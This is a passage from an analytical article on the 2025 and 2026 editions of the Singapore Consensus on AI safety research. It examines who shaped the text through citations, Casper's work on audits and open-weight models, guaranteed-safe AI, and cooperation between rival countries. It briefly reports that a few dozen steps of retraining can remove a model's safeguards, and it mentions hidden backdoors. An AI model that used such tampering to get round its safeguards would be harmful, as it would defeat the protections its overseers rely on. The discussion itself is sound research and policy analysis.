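There is no sign that anyone has revised the Consensus since July. Singapore's government has made other proposals on AI safety through diplomatic channels. At the United Nations in September, Foreign Minister Vivian Balakrishnan called for common rules and testing standards, and possibly a new international institution (CNA, *Singapore proposes UN framework for global AI safeguards*, 2026).

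At an online leaders' meeting hosted by Norway and Finland on 28 October, Prime Minister Lawrence Wong proposed an international pilot scheme for reporting serious AI incidents, according to AsiaOne's *PM Wong proposes international AI incident-reporting pilot to strengthen frontier AI safety* (2026). The 2026 edition also recommends shared incident reporting, but Wong's proposal is a separate initiative.

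## What the writers' own research supplied and what the contributors agreed to

In both editions, roughly one in every eight or nine references is to a work by someone who helped run the project. The count below includes every entry in each edition's main reference list that has a writing coordinator or a member of that edition's committee as an author.

| | 2025 edition | 2026 edition |
|---|---|---|
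| Coordinators and committee members | 12 | 21 |
| Entries in the reference list | 148 | 273 |
| Entries naming at least one of them | 18 (12%) | 30 (11%) |
| Different works, without repeats | 17 | 29 |
| Works co-written by Casper | 7 | 14 |

The count leaves out the Companion Report's separate references and an open letter on extinction risk that Bengio signed. The figures are minimums because both lists omit some names when a work has many authors.

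These shares are unsurprising in a survey of a small field, since the organisers recruited people whose papers were worth citing. But the works are unevenly spread among the writers. Casper co-wrote 7 of the 17 works in the list by Song, Xue and colleagues (2025) and almost half of those in the list by Bengio and colleagues. Bengio, Mindermann, Russell and Tegmark had four each in 2025, and Song had one.

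The count also understates the importance of the International AI Safety Report. Both editions rely on it throughout, but the 2026 list names the UK government as its author, so it is not counted in that column.

### Casper on audits and open-weight models

In a 2024 paper, *Black-Box Access Is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, Casper and his co-authors argued that auditors should be able to examine a model's internal workings and information about how the developer built it. With black-box access, an auditor can only send the model questions and read its answers.

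The 2025 passage on secure evaluation cites this paper but calls for a more restrictive, double-blind arrangement, in which evaluators cannot directly access the model's parameters and developers cannot see exactly which tests the evaluators run. Casper co-wrote two of the three works cited there.

In 2026 the same section opens with an uncited claim that there is "a solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more outside scrutiny. The sentence on double-blind testing now has four citations, at least two of them to papers that Casper co-wrote. The claim about access is plausible, since an auditor who can see more is unlikely to find less, but readers should know that a lead writer had been arguing for it.

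Casper also studies model tampering, altering a model's parameters or internal activity, for instance by training it further on harmful material. A 2025 paper by Che, Casper and colleagues recommends tampering as a test because an ability a developer has suppressed may return after a little retraining. Song and colleagues cite the paper for the finding that "dozens of steps" of retraining can undo safeguards. They also cite it for the view that tamper resistance could make closed models safer, which they attribute to "some researchers" without mentioning that a writing coordinator is one of them.

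By 2026 open-weight models had their own section, and Casper co-wrote the sources for at least nine of its fifteen citations. Six of those nine citations are almost certainly to one survey, *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. The section cites the survey when it recommends filtering training data, developing more durable ways to make models "unlearn" dangerous knowledge, and testing models after malicious retraining. The section's most striking result, from another of Casper's papers, is that removing text about biological hazards before training made a model over ten times more resistant to relearning the subject than methods applied after training did.

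This passage depends more heavily on one writer's research than any other examined here. Casper is an obvious person to cite on open-weight models, and the section also cites work from outside his circle. Still, the footnotes offer few independent views on these priorities.

### Tegmark, Russell and Bengio on guaranteed safety

Bengio, Russell and Tegmark co-wrote *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024), whose lead author, David Dalrymple, was an individual contributor to the 2025 edition of the Consensus. The paper proposes that developers write a mathematical model of how an AI system's actions affect the world, specify which effects are acceptable, and then prove that the system will stay within those limits, or at least put a bound on the probability that it won't. The strength of this guarantee depends on how accurate the model is.

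Song and colleagues gave this idea a section called "Guaranteed safety by design". It covers three lines of work: turning what a neural network has learned into ordinary code that people can verify, building verifiable models of the system's environment, and assembling large systems from small verified parts. For the first, it cites a paper from Tegmark's group. The later section on verification returns to the idea and cites Dalrymple again.

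The 2026 writers cover all of this in one short passage on verification, which they begin by conceding that the methods are not common or practical for the most advanced systems. The 2025 writers had already said that such methods could not give strong assurances about those systems, so the assessment changed less than the amount of space given to the methods.

The change may have happened because Tegmark had left the writing team by then, but it could just as well have been part of broader cuts. The 2026 writers also dropped the sections on model editing and on corrigibility (whether an AI system will let people correct it or shut it down).

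Both editions do reprint one contribution from Tegmark's organisation, FLI, a diagram that presents artificial general intelligence as the overlap of autonomy, generality and intelligence. It first appeared in *Keep the Future Human*, an essay by Anthony Aguirre that FLI published. It is not in the count because Aguirre had no credited role in either edition.

### Where "areas of mutual interest" comes from

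The argument that competitors can share some safety research rests mainly on *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025), by Bucknall, Siddiqui and colleagues. They take seriously the worry that cooperation can damage national security, but argue that the danger depends on the subject. Joint work could advance dangerous capabilities everywhere, help a rival catch up, reveal secrets about other strategic technology, or let a partner do damage, for example by hiding a backdoor in shared software.

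They then assess four kinds of research against these risks:

- **Verification** means checking a claim that somebody has already made, such as how much computing power a training run used. It need not reveal much else, though inspectors in a data centre might learn about its security. The authors compare it to the Open Skies Treaty, under which countries flew over one another's territory with sensors of an agreed resolution.
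- **Protocols**, such as a common definition of an AI incident, mostly record what all sides already know.
- **Infrastructure** is harder to share safely, because computing power provided for safety research can also train a harmful system.
- **Evaluations** are harder too, since tests for biological or nuclear capabilities can involve sensitive security information.

Bucknall and colleagues conclude that verification and protocols are the easier areas for rival countries to cooperate on, but add that countries need not avoid the other two. They did not set out to measure the benefits of cooperation in each area.

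The Consensus claims slightly more than its source does. Both editions cite the paper for a list of promising areas that includes "certain verification mechanisms, risk-management standards, and risk evaluations". The first two items match the paper's conclusion, but the paper lists evaluations among the more difficult subjects. The word "certain" may account for this difference, and the 2025 chapter on risk assessment does include a warning that methods for drawing out dangerous capabilities could be sensitive to share.

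The definition improved between editions. In 2025 an area of mutual interest was research that developers would find it in their own interest to share, which assumes a benefit that the paper had not studied. In 2026 it became research with "minimal downside risks", which is much closer to what the paper assessed. (The 2026 writers also date the paper to 2005 every time they cite it.)

Five of the paper's 22 authors are credited in the 2025 edition: Bengio, Mindermann, Saad Siddiqui, Fazl Barez and Robert Trager. Ben Bucknall is first credited in 2026, alongside Barez, Bengio and Mindermann. The shortened reference omits Bengio and Mindermann, so the table above excludes the paper. It came out in April 2025, the month of the first exchange, and having two authors inside the project probably helped it get cited so quickly.

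### Why a citation does not identify a writer

Citations are poor evidence of who wrote a passage, though they show which research it uses. Galeev is a lead writer of the 2026 edition but does not appear in its main reference list, while Russell has five works there and no writing role.

Contributors may also have supplied sources. Tan Zhi Xuan of the National University of Singapore, listed only as a contributor, co-wrote three of the works cited in 2026. Two support new passages on how AI agents deal with one another. Tan may have recommended the papers in a comment or drafted some of the text, or the coordinators may have found the papers on their own.

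Casper probably wrote the section on open-weight models, but its citations don't prove it, because a colleague who knew the subject would have cited many of the same papers.

### What the contributors agreed to

According to the 2025 credits page, contributors express views "in their individual capacities", which do not necessarily reflect those of their organisations. Listing an OpenAI employee or a government official therefore doesn't commit the company or the government to the text. The 2026 contributors' page omits this disclaimer, but nothing there suggests that employers had endorsed the text, so it makes sense to read its list of names the same way.

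Neither edition's account of the rounds of comment mentions a vote, a sign-off by contributors or a published record of their comments. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, by comparison, publishes reviewers' comments with its authors' replies. A name in the Consensus shows that the person took part. It is weaker evidence that they approved the final wording, and no evidence that they supported every item.

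Bengio and colleagues report a high level of agreement on priorities in their conclusion, but add that not all contributors agree on how to prioritise the research objectives. So the contributors broadly accepted a list of worthwhile problems but not an order of importance. The lack of an agreed order makes it harder to interpret the guide for policymakers, which is meant to present the research directions that "experts judge most urgent". The writers do not explain which experts made those judgements or how anyone collected them.

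Experts who disagree about the facts can still usefully agree on a list of research priorities. In 2025, the Singapore Consensus quoted the International AI Safety Report on whether people will lose control of advanced AI within several years, which some experts consider implausible and others likely. The writers treated this disagreement as a reason for more research, which is sound because people with opposite expectations can both want a better way to measure the risk.

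The word "consensus" is less convincing when the writers discuss politics. They argue in the 2026 conclusion that treating AI progress as a contest between rival powers does not serve the people of any country well. The contributors include government officials and employees of competing companies, and without a sign-off there is no way to tell how many of them agree.

The Companion Report's standard is easier to check. Its writers looked for cases where several developers or official bodies had separately adopted or recommended the same principle, and treated these as signs of convergence, which readers can check against the sources. The writers call their findings exploratory and admit that there is less convergence than in more established areas of AI risk.

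In their OECD article, IMDA's officials hoped for a common language for Southeast Asian states. This requires only modest agreement, because governments can use a shared vocabulary and a list of open problems without deciding which problem comes first.

### Did a small group choose the agenda?

Published criticism of the Consensus by name is scarce, so the main objection to its representativeness has to be inferred from the credits. Attendance was by invitation. Many of the people in charge had worked together on the International AI Safety Report, which then became the main source for the Consensus. All eight members of the first committee stayed for the second edition. Everyone else received a draft whose structure was already in place, and adding a paragraph to a draft is much easier than changing its subject.

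Outside opinion does little to settle the matter. The Center for AI Safety remarked mildly that the document broke no new technical ground, and the center's director, Dan Hendrycks, is credited in both editions. Much of the praise came from participants, especially Tegmark.

Bucknall and colleagues see joint reviews of scientific evidence as a promising form of cooperation between rivals, but warn that political pressure could turn such reviews towards national interests. A document that a government commissioned and its officials helped write is exposed to that risk, even if nobody has shown any interference.

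The range of participants is the best argument against the concern that the text favours one country or company. They came from 11 countries in 2025 and 13 in 2026, and both lists include staff of competing American laboratories, Chinese research institutions and several government safety institutes. The 2026 list adds people from Alibaba, Ant Group, ByteDance and Huawei, and an official from India's Ministry of Electronics and IT. If the text had plainly favoured one country or company, participants from the others would probably have resisted it.

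This answers the charge of national or commercial bias better than the charge that the contributors share an outlook. Most people at an AI safety meeting, whatever their nationality, already think the subject deserves more money and attention. The writers did take some account of the field's critics. In 2026 they warned against "pluralism washing", meaning technical attempts to represent diverse values that distract from systematic bias and unequal power.

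The writers also acknowledged that they had drafted the document in English, with contributors from only some parts of the world, and that an estimated 6.8 billion people do not use generative AI. Inviting contributors from more countries would partly address these limitations. Publishing the comments would be easier, and would let outsiders see who objected to what and how the writers responded.
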